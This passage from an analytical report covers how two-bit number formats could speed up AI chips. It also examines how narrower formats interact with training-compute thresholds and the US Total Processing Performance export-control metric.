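3. Chips also gain native two-bit arithmetic at twice the FP4 rate, and models tolerate two-bit activations.

The decode speed in the table is for the mixture-of-experts model from the earlier example, which has 600 billion weights and serves 64 users, each with a 2-gigabyte cache. Two-bit weights make its decode step 1.43 times as fast. The speed for long prompts is based on the assumption that half of the processing time goes to multiplications that could use two bits. Doubling the speed of those multiplications makes the whole job 1.33 times as fast.

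| Scenario | Peak throughput | Long prompts | Decode |
|---|---|---|---|
| No gain below four bits | 4.7 times (163 PFLOPS) | 4.7 times | 4.7 times |
| Smaller weights in memory only | 4.7 times (163 PFLOPS) | 4.7 times | 6.6 times |
| Native two-bit arithmetic | 9.3 times (326 PFLOPS) | 6.2 times | 6.6 times |

Doubling every year, as in the thousandfold decade, would give 32 times. Even native two-bit arithmetic reaches less than a third of that.

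The decode gain from smaller weights varies with the workload. For the conventional model with 100 billion weights, the five-year gain would be 8.1 times with one user and 5.4 times with 64 users. Longer contexts would reduce the gain further, unless the cache shrank too.

Hardware for the scenario with smaller weights already exists or is close, in Rubin's three-bit table and Trainium 4's decoder. However, large models with two-bit weights still lose accuracy on hard problems. The native scenario needs much more, because no large language model is known to work well with both weights and activations in two bits. If a chip with two-bit arithmetic did arrive, it would probably come near the end of the five years, when most installed chips would still lack it.

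The growth rate within a format matters more than the choice of scenario. Over five years, performance grows 2.5-fold at 20% a year and 7.6-fold at 50%. That is a threefold difference, whereas native two-bit arithmetic at most doubles performance under these assumptions. A one-time step is also more valuable when growth is slow. A doubling equals 2.3 years of growth at 36% a year but 3.8 years at 20%. If transistors stopped improving, steps like this would be among the few gains left.

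Missing one format step would barely affect the world's total AI compute. Epoch AI estimates that this capacity has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022, mostly because companies buy more chips. At that rate, a doubling in performance from a narrower format equals seven months of growth.

### Compute thresholds and export rules

Governments use operation counts to decide which models need oversight and which chips need an export license. Narrower formats affect these two decisions differently.

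Rules for models can set a threshold in total training operations, such as $10^{26}$. The number of operations depends on the model and its training data, so it stays the same whether the chip multiplies in 16 bits or in four, but the time needed changes. At 20% utilization, 10,000 B300 GPUs would take 231 days to perform $10^{26}$ operations in BF16, 116 days in FP8 and 39 days in FP4. Real training runs would gain less, because they keep many operations at higher precision and utilization falls as peak throughput rises.

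Epoch AI projected that about 30 notable models would be trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations by the start of 2027, and over 200 by the start of 2030. Training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year, so if four-bit training doubled compute once more, models would cross this threshold only about five months earlier.

Weighting a training threshold by bit width would be a mistake. A developer training in FP4 could then do four times as many operations as one using BF16 before reaching the limit, even though four-bit training reduces model quality very little.

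Export rules for chips do use such a weighting. Shafiq and Biewer describe the American measure, Total Processing Performance (TPP), as twice the number of multiply-and-add operations in trillions per second, times the bit length. The factor of two turns each multiply-and-add into two operations. For the B300 and two imaginary extensions of it, this gives:

| Format | Peak (PFLOPS) | TPP |
|---|---|---|
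| BF16 | 2.5 | 40,000 |
| FP8 | 5 | 40,000 |
| FP4 | 15 | 60,000 |
| Two bits, twice as fast as FP4 | 30 | 60,000 |
| Two bits, three times as fast as FP4 | 45 | 90,000 |

The weighting keeps a chipmaker from crossing a limit just by adding a narrower mode with proportional speed. It also allows more operations under a fixed limit as formats narrow. Shafiq and Biewer give limits of 21,000 TPP and 6,500 gigabytes per second of memory bandwidth, below which American rules treat a chip more leniently. A chip just under the TPP limit could perform about 2.6 quadrillion operations per second in eight bits, 5.2 in four and 10.5 in two. If models worked as well in two bits as in four, the TPP limit would in effect double.

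For mixed formats, TPP depends on how bit length is defined. If a unit multiplies two-bit weights by eight-bit activations, using the activations' bit length gives a TPP four times as high as using the weights' bit length.

Compressed storage gets around both limits. It leaves the multipliers unchanged, so TPP stays the same, and the bandwidth limit is set in bytes rather than weights. At 6,500 gigabytes per second, a chip can read 11.6 trillion NVFP4 weights per second, or 20.8 trillion if each is stored in 2.5 bits. The limits leave a larger gap for chips that keep the model in on-chip memory, because external memory bandwidth doesn't measure how fast those chips read weights. Groq's processor, for example, has no high-bandwidth memory, as Shafiq and Biewer point out.

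A regulator could tighten the bandwidth limit to account for two-bit weights, but the right adjustment would depend on which models people run. Software can also unpack low-bit weights on chips that are already abroad, so no rule about new hardware could prevent all of the gain.
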